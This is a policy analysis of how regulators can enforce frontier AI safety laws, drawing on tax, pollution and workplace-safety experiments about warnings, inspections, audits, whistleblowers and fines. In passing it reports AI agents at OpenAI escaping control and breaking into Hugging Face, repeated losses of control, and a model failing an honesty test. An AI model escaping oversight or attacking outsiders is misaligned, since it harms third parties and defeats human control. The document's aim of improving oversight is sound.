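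## Warnings, inspections and publicity

When a regulator warns a firm, it tells the firm what penalties will follow if it does not comply. Because the warning itself imposes no penalty, it gives managers a new reason to comply only if it changes what they believe about their chance of being caught or the punishment they would face.

### Letters to lead-paint contractors

Sanding or scraping old paint can release toxic lead dust. The EPA therefore requires contractors who do such work in homes, childcare facilities and preschools built before 1978 to hold a certificate in lead safety. In California, only about 3% of the contractors whose licences suggested they did this work had the certificate.

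Renovation contractors had little to fear from enforcement. EPA inspected fewer than 0.5% of the country's renovators a year, and the maximum penalty was $40,576 per violation. Even if every inspection had ended in one maximum penalty, a contractor's expected cost would have been about $200 a year. A contractor who came to believe that the chance of inspection was 5% would put that cost at about $2,000, even if the actual inspection rate had not changed.

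In *Sending a Message*, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a letter could change contractors' behaviour in this way. In early 2023 EPA wrote to 20,000 uncertified Californian contractors, and the researchers also followed 5,000 who received nothing. Every letter explained the rule, how to apply for a certificate and the possible penalties. One group received only this information, and the other three each received an additional passage. The threatening version said that EPA gave priority to inspecting firms without certificates and that many of those firms paid penalties. The moral version described what lead does to children and adults. The commercial version said that the retailer Home Depot hired only certified contractors for this work.

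The table shows the share of each group that obtained a certificate within four months.

| Letter | All contractors | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Information only | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Information and threat of inspection | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Information and moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Information and commercial benefit | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

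The threat worked better than either friendlier message, although the EPA had no money for extra inspections. This counts against Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to keep punishment in the background. The threat's advantage over plain information came entirely from contractors who had never held a certificate. Those whose certificates had lapsed responded about equally to the threat and to plain information, so the threat did not put off people who had complied before.

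The moral appeal put some contractors off. Short and colleagues suspect that those who had already trained in lead safety resented the suggestion that they were endangering children. Most people think it is wrong to poison a child, but they may not feel the same about letting a certificate expire. Much of what SB 53 requires is also paperwork, and a developer that considers itself careful could also resent being lectured about catastrophe over a missing document.

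Most of the improvement came from receiving any letter. A letter that only gave information raised the certification rate from 0.2% to 4.0%, and adding a threat raised it by only another 0.8 percentage points. The plain letter told some contractors about the rule, reminded others, and showed all of them that EPA knew they existed. A frontier developer already knows the law and that the regulator is watching. Short and colleagues caution that large companies with sophisticated risk analysis may respond differently, particularly to an empty threat.

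They also warn that the effect may fade once contractors notice that no inspector comes. AI developers would notice much sooner, because each can see how the regulator treats the other four or five. EPA could influence thousands of small businesses without adding inspections, but if an AI regulator threatened to act and then did nothing, every developer would take its next warning less seriously.

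The outcome in this experiment was also very easy to achieve, since contractors get the certificate by applying online. The researchers did not observe whether anyone then sealed off a room or cleaned up the dust properly. A similar letter might well get a developer to publish a missing report, which is the easiest part of compliance.

A useful warning to a frontier developer would have to tell it something about its own case. During the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, California's Attorney General could have written to OpenAI explaining how he read the company's framework, which safeguards he thought were missing and when he would go to court. OpenAI knew what SB 53 required, but not whether the state accepted its reading. The European Commission's reminder that it can recall models was less informative, but may have changed how willing developers think the Commission is to use that power.

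### Minnesota's tax letters

People with good advisers may respond to a warning in ways the authority did not intend. In January 1995, Minnesota's Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and that it might also examine earlier years if it found irregularities. This warning was firmer than EPA's, which had only hinted at an inspection.

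*The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared these taxpayers with a control group that received no letter. Among people with incomes of up to $100,000, who made up 97% of taxpayers, those who received the letter reported $1,131 more income on average and paid $87 more state tax, an increase of about 6%. The effect was larger, at $186 or almost 10% more tax, for people who had business or farm income and paid estimated tax, which means that no employer had withheld all the tax they owed.

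A later paper on the same letters, *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found no statistically significant effect on people without these opportunities to evade. That fits the idea that warnings work by changing people's beliefs. A threat to check a return matters much more to a farmer paid in cash than to someone whose employer has already reported their wages.

The results for people with incomes above $100,000 were different and harder to interpret. This group had fewer than 600 people, including controls, and their incomes varied so much from year to year that the average change was uninformative. Coleman therefore also used a test that is not sensitive to extreme changes, and found that the letter modestly reduced reported income and tax. However, recipients were also more likely than the control group to declare certain extra items of income. Blumenthal, Christian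 and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, describe the fall in high earners' reported income as sharp.

They suggest that an audit can be a negotiation, with the tax return as the opening offer. A wealthy taxpayer who knows an auditor is coming, and expects to settle between the two sides' positions, has a reason to report less income. A taxpayer with a simpler return has less room to bargain and is more likely to declare the income and avoid trouble.

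Frontier developers resemble the wealthy taxpayers in that they have excellent lawyers, face rules that are open to interpretation, and know far more than the officials who question them. A developer that expects an investigation may hand over as little as it can at first and provide more only when the regulator presses. California accuses OpenAI of doing something like this when answering subpoenas, and OpenAI disputes the accusation. A regulator that announces an examination should therefore decide in advance exactly which records it wants, so that the company's first offer does not determine the scope of the examination.

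The Minnesota experiment also found that people whose returns the department had corrected the year before paid more tax after receiving a warning. People presumably find a warning more believable when it comes from an authority that has already caught them. This gives AI regulators, most of whom have not yet penalised anyone, a reason to expect little from warnings until they have completed a case.

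### A letter or a visit

American employers withhold tax from their workers' wages and pass it on to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). At the end of 2014 the IRS identified 12,172 firms that seemed at some risk of falling behind on these payments. It randomly assigned each firm to receive no contact, a letter about its falling payments and the possible penalties, or a visit from an IRS officer, who discussed the firm's payments and explained how the IRS collects unpaid tax. Firms that still looked risky three months later received a second letter or visit.

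| | Letter | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of firms paying any of this tax, one quarter later (58% without contact) | +3 points | +12.9 points |
| Change four quarters later | No clear effect | +6.9 points |
| Extra tax per firm over the year | $322, too uncertain to distinguish from zero | $10,233 |
| Cost to the IRS of each contact | $4 | $220 |

The firms in the control group also started paying more, because many had only been through a few bad months. The figures in the table exclude this recovery.

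Visits also affected firms that the IRS had not contacted. On average, each firm in the experiment shared an individual tax preparer with 23 other businesses. A year after a visit, these businesses were each paying about $243 more tax per quarter. Over the year, the extra tax from a preparer's other clients came to $12,258 per visit, more than the extra tax from the visited firm itself. The effect took several quarters to appear, probably because preparers speak to most clients only occasionally. There was no effect among firms that shared only a large tax preparation company, and no strong evidence of one among neighbouring firms.

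Including revenue from the preparers' other clients, a visit brought in about $102 for each dollar spent and a letter about $80, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell the two apart. A tax office that supervises millions of firms therefore has good reason to keep sending letters. For a regulator with only five to ten frontier developers to supervise, the low price of a letter is no advantage, and it should choose whichever method has the larger effect on each company.

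The results do not show why visits worked better. A visiting officer can answer questions and is harder to ignore than a letter. A visit also shows that the authority is willing to spend time on the firm, and such evidence could change a developer's expectations too. But the median firm in the experiment was far smaller than any frontier developer, since even the largest tenth included firms with only 67 employees, and the IRS was asking for a fairly clear amount of money.

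Spillover through advisers may also occur in AI, though in a different form. Frontier developers have their own legal departments, but they draw on a small pool of outside testers and law firms, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to hire independent auditors. If a regulator explained what was wrong with one company's tests, that company's auditor would probably look for the same fault at the next client. This could spread good methods quickly, but it could also spread knowledge of what the regulator fails to check.

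### California's safety inspections

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can give very inaccurate estimates of what inspections achieve, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). Researchers can avoid this problem in California, where the workplace safety agency chooses some workplaces for inspection at random.

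*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that a government agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs.

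The two figures make it less likely that inspected firms merely learned to report fewer injuries. If firms had hidden minor accidents, the average cost of the injuries they still reported should have risen. If both figures cover the same injuries, that average instead fell by about a fifth, which suggests that serious injuries declined as well.

The researchers also found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, or made firms more likely to close. A sample of this size could miss a small loss, but the result is strong evidence against the claim that inspections seriously harm employers. It is less clear what made workplaces safer, because an inspection can lead to a fine and the study measured the combined effect of inspections and any fines that followed.

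Environmental regulators have less evidence of this kind. Short and colleagues cite a 2018 review of empirical research on environmental law that found no experiments. Economists had carried out a few, however, including a Norwegian field experiment that Telle (2013) analysed in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*.

Inspections could help most in AI where a developer would want to fix a fault if it knew about it. OpenAI allegedly learned of the Hugging Face attack only from Hugging Face. An inspector who had asked staff to show how they would notice an escaped agent might have exposed that weakness earlier, and the company would have had good reason to correct it. Employers in California also benefited when injuries fell, because their compensation costs fell too. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would be much less welcome, and the safety inspections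 provide little evidence of how a company would respond to it.

Researchers also could not repeat the Californian study on frontier developers. The study needed hundreds of workplaces to detect a 9% change in injuries, even though injuries are common. A regulator with five companies would instead have to look at whether each one corrected the faults that inspectors found, and how long it took.

### Inspectors who miss things

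Inspections can also make compliance worse. A taxpayer whose auditor misses most of their hidden income learns that hiding it is safe. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied how much undeclared income an audit uncovered. People complied more after effective audits and less after ineffective ones.

Inspectors are most likely to overlook complicated cases. In random audits of individuals for the tax years 2006 to 2013, the IRS found less than 1% of income unreported among the richest 0.01% of taxpayers. The audits were good at catching simple evasion, such as unreported self-employment earnings, but they missed more sophisticated schemes that took specialist staff and additional information to detect. A regulator that took the results at face value would have mistaken the very rich for unusually honest taxpayers.

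An inspector who checks only that an AI developer has published the right documents could make the same mistake. A developer that passes a superficial test of its model may conclude that it can do less. A regulator therefore needs to recruit people who understand the models, or appoint experts who do, before it starts inspecting.

Even a competent inspection can leave a firm feeling safe from another one for a while. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) describe a "bomb-crater effect" seen in experiments, in which people report less income just after an audit. The usual explanation is that they wrongly think another audit is very unlikely soon, like a soldier who shelters in a fresh crater because he thinks a second shell will not land there. A regulator that oversees few companies can avoid this by returning at irregular intervals or by keeping staff at each company.

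OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has concentrated inspections on workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, under a programme that Arnold Ventures describes in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. An AI regulator can visit every frontier developer, so it has to choose which activities to inspect inside each company. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, which suggests that inspectors should spend at least as much time on unreleased models as on the products customers use.

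### Publishing violations

OSHA also issues press releases about some of the violations it finds. Short and colleagues cite Matthew Johnson's 2020 study, *Regulation by Shaming*, which found that this publicity made enforcement a stronger deterrent even though the chance of an inspection stayed the same. A press release costs an agency very little, and it can make one inspection influence many firms that no inspector has visited.

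The threat of publicity can also work as a warning. Holz, List and colleagues worked with the Dominican Republic's tax authority to send messages to more than 56,000 firms and 28,000 self-employed people (*The 100 Million Nudge*). Messages that highlighted prison sentences or the public disclosure of tax evaders greatly increased compliance. Few frontier developers expect an executive to go to prison over a safety framework, but they do care about their reputations.

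Frontier developers already hear about one another's troubles, so a press release would be useful mainly as an authoritative account of what happened. So far the public has mostly had accusations from the Midas Project and denials from the companies, and customers and investors have no good way to tell who is right. If officials had examined the tests behind the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and published their findings, they would have settled the dispute between OpenAI's critics and its defenders.

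A regulator should publish good results as well as bad ones, because publishing only violations may make noncompliance look normal to developers. Minnesota also sent 20,000 taxpayers a letter explaining that most people pay their taxes honestly, and Coleman found that it modestly increased the income they reported and the tax they paid. Another 20,000 received a letter about the schools and services that taxes pay for, which had no clear effect. Short and colleagues decided against telling lead-paint contractors what their peers did, because hardly any of them had certificates and saying so would have made noncompliance look normal.

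A developer can also learn from being compared with its rivals. Short and colleagues cite an experiment by Dietrich Earnhart and Paul Ferraro in which facilities that discharged waste water complied better after receiving a letter comparing their discharges with those of their peers. A frontier developer knows its own precautions but can only guess at the confidential parts of its rivals'. If a regulator told it that its rivals monitored all their internal agents and it did not, the company would have one less excuse for cutting corners. It would also have more reason to expect restraint from others, which it needs in an assurance problem. The regulator would have to combine the information without revealing trade secrets, which is hard with so few firms.

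### When publicity discourages disclosure

OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, so a firm could not avoid the press release by withholding information. AI regulators depend much more on what companies choose to test and report. Grok Code Fast 1's failure on a test of honesty became known because xAI published the score. If a regulator had responded with a damaging press release, xAI would have had a reason to publish less next time, or to remove the threshold it had missed from its framework.

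Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that an optional test will embarrass it, and that the publicity would cost it $50 million. Running the test and publishing the result has an expected cost of $10 million, not counting the work involved. A company that expects less than $10 million in benefit from being open will skip the test or keep the result to itself. Either way, the public learns nothing from the test, and if the company skips it, its own engineers don't learn about any fault it would have revealed.

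A legal duty to publish removes only some of this incentive. A company that fears bad publicity can still make vaguer promises in its framework and pick easier tests, since developers choose most of the tests they report under SB 53. None of the experiments above measured this effect, and companies have other reasons to be open, such as recruiting researchers who care about safety. But the incentive is strong enough that a regulator should plan for it.

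One precaution is to publicise concealment more harshly than bad results. A company that finds a fault, reports it promptly and delays the release has done what the law is meant to encourage, and an official account of the episode should say so. A company that leaves a required result out of its report deserves public criticism. OpenAI's case will influence how other developers judge the risks of disclosure. OpenAI voluntarily announced the Hugging Face attack, and California later sued the company. The state's complaint concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them, but a cautious lawyer at another developer might still advise saying less.

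The other precaution is to publish findings from tests that the developer did not choose. The EU's AI Office can run or commission such tests, but California cannot under SB 53. The state's yearly incident summaries will also be anonymous, which gives companies less reason to hide an incident but means that the summaries will not damage the reputation of a developer that caused one.

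## How violations come to light

Regulators can act only on violations they know about, and they learn most of what they know about frontier AI from the developers, who can look up what their models did. Models on sale also leave traces in users' complaints, press coverage and researchers' tests, but models used only in-house leave none, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit detailed trial protocols before they start testing.

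Officials can learn of a violation in four main ways: the company reports itself, an outside auditor finds it, an employee speaks up, or the regulator runs its own tests. A victim may also notice, as Hugging Face did, but only after the harm has happened.

### When a company will report itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement. Suppose a company has broken a rule that carries a fine of *F*, and the regulator has a probability *p* of finding out. If the company stays silent, it pays *pF* on average. If it reports itself, it pays a smaller penalty, *r*, for certain. A company that cares only about money will therefore report when *r* < *pF*. With a $1 million fine and a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty after reporting must be under $200,000 for the company to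 come forward.

An 80% discount for companies that confess hardly weakens deterrence. Suppose breaking the rule would save a company $150,000, but without a discount it would expect to pay $200,000 in penalties, so it obeys. If companies that confess pay $199,000, breaking the rule still costs more than it saves. But if they pay only $50,000, the company can break the rule, confess and come out $100,000 ahead. The regulator should therefore set the reduced penalty just below the expected penalty, *pF*. It then saves the money it would have spent on catching companies that now confess, and those companies pay a predictable sum instead of risking a large one.

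SB 53 rightly penalises a developer for failing to report a critical safety incident but not for having one, so an honest report carries no penalty under SB 53 itself. But a company that discovers it has broken its own framework is not guaranteed a lower penalty for reporting the violation. Unless the Attorney General chooses to be lenient, the company risks $1 million if it speaks up and, with a 20% chance of being caught, only $200,000 on average if it keeps quiet.

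A fine is also a small part of what a frontier developer stands to lose. Suppose a violation carries a $1 million fine, has a one-in-five chance of being discovered if the developer stays silent, and would cost it $50 million in lost business however the news came out. Reporting in public would then cost at least $50 million, even if the regulator waived the fine, while silence would have an expected cost of a fifth of $51 million, or $10.2 million. To make reporting worthwhile, the regulator would need to fine concealment more than $200 million or take reports in confidence. California takes incident reports in confidence, which probably makes developers more willing to send them but leaves the public less informed.

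### What companies confess to

A company cannot report a violation it has not found, and it may prefer not to look if reporting could lead to a fine. An expensive review of the brewer Coors' operations in Colorado found that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. When Coors disclosed the emissions, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for a problem the state would never have found by itself. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) recount the case in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a study of how the EPA tried to remove this disincentive to look.

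Under the Audit Policy, which the EPA adopted in 1995, a fine has two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the other punishes the company according to how serious the offence was. The EPA waives the second part if the company finds the violation through regular self-audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. Because the company still has to give up its gains, it cannot profit by breaking the rule and confessing. The waiver does not apply to repeated violations or to those that may cause serious harm.

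Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed under the policy, but only 17% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. In one EPA newsletter, 511 of 600 disclosed violations came from a single telephone company, GTE, which had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. These disclosures had some value, because firefighters would want to know about the acid. The fines that the EPA proposed before any discount also suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious than those it found itself. That may be partly because the policy excluded the worst cases, but an AI regulator that offered a similar discount would probably still hear about late documents more often than about dangerous models.

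Companies were also more likely to report their own violations when they thought the regulator might catch them anyway. Toffel and Short cite research, including their own, in which facilities reported themselves more often after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled them out for closer attention. Kaplow and Shavell's condition predicts this, because a higher chance of detection raises the expected penalty for staying silent. A regulator therefore cannot use self-reports as a substitute for inspections.

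Injury reporting in the United States shows that many employers don't report when they run almost no risk of being penalized for it. Certain employers must send OSHA a yearly summary of injuries at each workplace. According to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, employers sent summaries for only 35% of the workplaces covered in 2016 and 46% in 2018. In 2019 OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have reported. It mailed reminders to about 27,000 of them, and over nearly two years it cited 255 employers for failing to report, or roughly one for every 860 it had identified.

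OSHA issued those citations only after inspections, and it inspected less than half of 1% of workplaces in 2019, according to GAO testimony quoted in *OSHA inspects less than one-half of 1% of firms yearly* (People's World). OSHA also uses the summaries to decide where to inspect, so an employer with many injuries could lower its chance of a visit by not sending one. OSHA later tripled its reminders and began searching nationwide for employers that had not reported. Citations rose from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022, and more workplaces sent in their summaries. GAO credits the whole effort, so it is unclear how much the citations contributed.

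Even employers that file reports may leave injuries out. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a comparison of records in six states, in which the official survey of employers missed almost 340,000 injuries that had kept someone off work. Compensation claims missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 appeared in neither. Some employers may be dishonest, but employers also depend on workers to tell their managers about injuries, which many workers find difficult (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*). An AI developer likewise cannot report an escape that its engineers have missed. By contrast, if California is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents far more often than it disclosed, the company knew about the undisclosed incidents.

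### Records kept by someone else

A Danish experiment shows how much honest tax reporting depends on whether the authorities have another source of information. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

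Third parties reported 95% of all income, so Danes evaded tax on only about 2% of income overall. The 37% figure suggests that this total was low because most Danes had little chance to cheat, not because they are unusually honest. The researchers did not assign types of income at random, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, but only an implausibly large difference in character could explain a gap this size.

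People who had been audited also reported substantially more of their income the next year, which is the opposite of the bomb-crater effect. Kleven and colleagues suggest that the audit made them think they were more likely to get caught.

Frontier developers are the only source for nearly everything they tell a regulator, much as taxpayers are for income that no one else reports. Lawmakers could give the regulator a second source for some facts. A cloud company that rents computers to a developer knows roughly how much computing the developer used, and could report it directly to the regulator, as a bank reports interest to the tax authority. That would help to show whether a developer had trained a model above a legal threshold, although the regulator would need another check for developers that own their data centres. Suppliers don't know whether a model deceived its testers, so to find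 that out a regulator needs someone inside the company or with access to its systems.

### Who chooses the auditor

An outside auditor can supply that access, but in most industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the company does neither. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an audit every year. They changed how the audits worked for a random half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories.

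| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A common pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |
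| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the ordinary system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Clients typically paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably skipped some of them. Auditors wrote what their clients wanted even though Gujarat recertified them every two years, did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

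Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully for plants in the reformed group, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than better auditors. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large breaches, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Honest auditing might have reduced pollution much less without penalties.

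Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. A plant can still pay a randomly assigned auditor for a false reading if nobody repeats the readings. Even when readings are repeated, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency if plants still choose their auditors.

Illinois has adopted outside audits without this package. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that the developer itself must hire the auditor every year. The ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. With only five to ten frontier developers in the country, an auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its business.

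An auditor chosen by the developer may still find faults that the developer is glad to correct. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. The arrangement is weakest when a finding would delay a profitable release, because that is when the developer most wants the auditor to be lenient.

The state could approve a list of auditors, assign one to each developer and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. Companies would object that an auditor they didn't choose might leak their secrets or not understand their systems. These concerns are reasonable, and the state could partly address them by setting security and technical requirements for the list. Repeating audits to check them would be harder, because two experts may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard was adequate, whereas two engineers who measure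 the same chimney a few days apart can expect similar numbers. If there were five developers, rechecking one audit in five would cover only one developer a year, so it would make more sense to repeat a few tests from every audit.

### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a violation months before an auditor arrives. When many employees know, the chance that at least one reports it can be high even if each is unlikely to. Suppose 20 people know that a company broke its framework, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If retaliation against one employee cuts the others' chance to 1% each, the total falls to about 18%. With a $1 million fine, the expected fine for a company that stays silent drops from about $330,000 to $180,000, so protecting whistleblowers also gives companies more reason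 to report themselves.

SB 53 bars retaliation only against "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computers and sees an escaped agent may fall outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law, but a serious danger can be legal. Most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, apparently did not violate SB 53. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

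Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act. But Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster, protects employees who raise AI safety concerns and creates confidential channels for them.

Some disputes would be hard to judge from outside under any of these laws. Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher who has been working with an outside group that evaluates its models. The developer says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information. The researcher says talking to the evaluators was part of the job, and that the developer is putting its own interests before safety.

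Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect sensitive information, and a researcher who works with outside evaluators has to share some of it. Even if the researcher were right on every point, SB 53 might not protect them, because it covers reports to government authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, colleagues who are unsure what the researcher did wrong may tell evaluators less. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by publishing rules on what staff may share with an approved evaluator and requiring developers to honour them.

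Job security also affects more ordinary reports. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two registers of workplace injuries and used their overlap to estimate the share of injuries missing from both. This was 22.6% among workers in insecure jobs and 15% among those in standard ones. Frontier AI researchers are much better paid and can usually find other work, which should make them more willing to report. But safety teams are small, so a company may easily guess who sent an anonymous tip.

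### The regulator's own tests

A regulator that can test models itself depends less on others to disclose violations. The EU has the strongest powers to do this but a small staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's powers took effect in August. If they worked only on the five to ten American frontier developers, there would be four to seven officials for each. That is a higher ratio than OSHA's, but OSHA's inspectors do not have to invent the tests they use, and the AI Office also has to cover European and Chinese companies.

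Even with more staff, officials would have trouble knowing when to test in-house models. They can time tests of a product to its release, but a company can keep changing an in-house model, by training it on new data or connecting it to other systems, without ever releasing it. Kwon and Casper point out that EU rules call for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but let the provider decide which changes are material. California receives summaries of internal risk every three months, without the test data behind them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in less than three days, so officials could have missed the attack even if they had read every summary on time.

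A small team can do more by checking other people's work than by testing everything itself. If a developer misreports ten of 100 test results and officials repeat 20 chosen at random, they have about a 90% chance of catching at least one false result, as long as the developer cannot predict which ones they will pick. If only one of the 100 is false, the chance is 20%. Officials should therefore always repeat the few tests on which a dangerous release would depend, and choose at random among the rest.

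## Fines

A fine gives a company a financial reason to obey, whatever its managers think of the rule. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition for when that reason is strong enough. A company that cares only about profit will obey if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that it will have to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is what it gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer could gain $500 million by releasing a model a month early, in breach of its own framework, with a one-in-four chance of being fined. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.25) to make the breach unprofitable on average. A $1 billion fine would still leave the developer $250 million ahead on average.

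The one-in-four probability, *p*, includes the chance that the regulator detects the breach and the chance that it then brings a case and wins. If it has an even chance of noticing the breach and an even chance of winning, *p* is one quarter. Everyone knew that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, so the uncertainty was whether the state could win. Clearer wording in the law would have raised *p* without more inspectors. Raising *p* from one quarter to one half would halve the necessary fine, to $1 billion.

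A fine deters a company less the later it has to be paid. If a case takes three years and the company values money 20% less for each year it is delayed, a $2 billion fine deters it about as much as an immediate fine of $1 billion. The regulator would have to fine it about $3.9 billion to match the effect of an immediate $2 billion fine.

### What the legal maximums can deter

Anthropic is a convenient test case because it has published its accounts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $128,000 a minute.

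The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the 3% ceiling on turnover "in the preceding financial year", so the maximum fine depends on when the Commission imposes it. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and a fine imposed in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion.

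The table applies each ceiling to a developer of Anthropic's size and keeps the assumed one-in-four chance of paying.

| Ceiling | Amount | Time to earn it at the third-quarter rate | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $250,000 |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $750,000 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, if a court counts 80 violations by each of two defendants | $400,000 | 3 minutes | $100,000 |
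| EU, fine imposed in 2026 | $138 million | 18 hours | $35 million |
| EU, fine imposed in 2027 | $1.5 billion | 8 days | $380 million |

None of these would deter the $500 million breach. A ceiling based on last year's turnover is weakest against the fastest-growing companies. A full year at the third-quarter pace would bring in $68 billion and raise the EU ceiling to just over $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue, which would barely be enough to deter the breach.

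The last column matters more than the minutes and days. In a study of American pulp and paper mills, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) caution that a fine should be compared with the profit from the violation, not with the plant's whole revenue. A $1 million fine is trivial to Anthropic, but it is enough to make the company file a report that takes a few days of staff time. The state fines are still far too small to make a developer hold back a model.

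The Unfair Competition Law sets no fixed limit on total penalties, because the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Counting only the 27 losses of control that California says OpenAI has disclosed, at $2,500 each for each defendant, would give $135,000. Rijo (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that the count is further complicated because the state's press release lists at least 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint describes only some of the losses of control as attacks on outsiders.

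At the other extreme, a court could count the people whom OpenAI's statements about safety misled. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If a court counted one in a thousand of them, which is purely an assumption, the two defendants would owe $4.5 billion. A company facing a range from $135,000 to several billion dollars cannot work out *pF* in advance. That uncertainty may frighten a cautious board, but a bolder one can convince itself that the lowest figure is likely.

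Other governments can increase the amount a developer has to pay. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Those suits concern different conduct, but they show that several states can pursue the same developer under existing laws. If eight states each had an independent 10% chance of bringing and winning a case over the same release, the chance that at least one would succeed is 57%.

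### Fines on pulp and paper mills

The best-known study of the effect of fines covers the same industry as the research on the social licence. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American mills under 23 state and federal authorities. It covered two common kinds of water pollution, suspended solids and waste that uses up oxygen as it decays. Mills had to report their own discharges every month, so regulators usually knew about violations even without an inspection.

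The authorities recorded 423 violations over nine years but issued only 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. Spread over all the violations, that comes to about $2,700 each, which looks far too little to change what a large mill does.

In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In an average month, a little over 2% of mills were in violation, so a drop of two-thirds would leave fewer than 1%.

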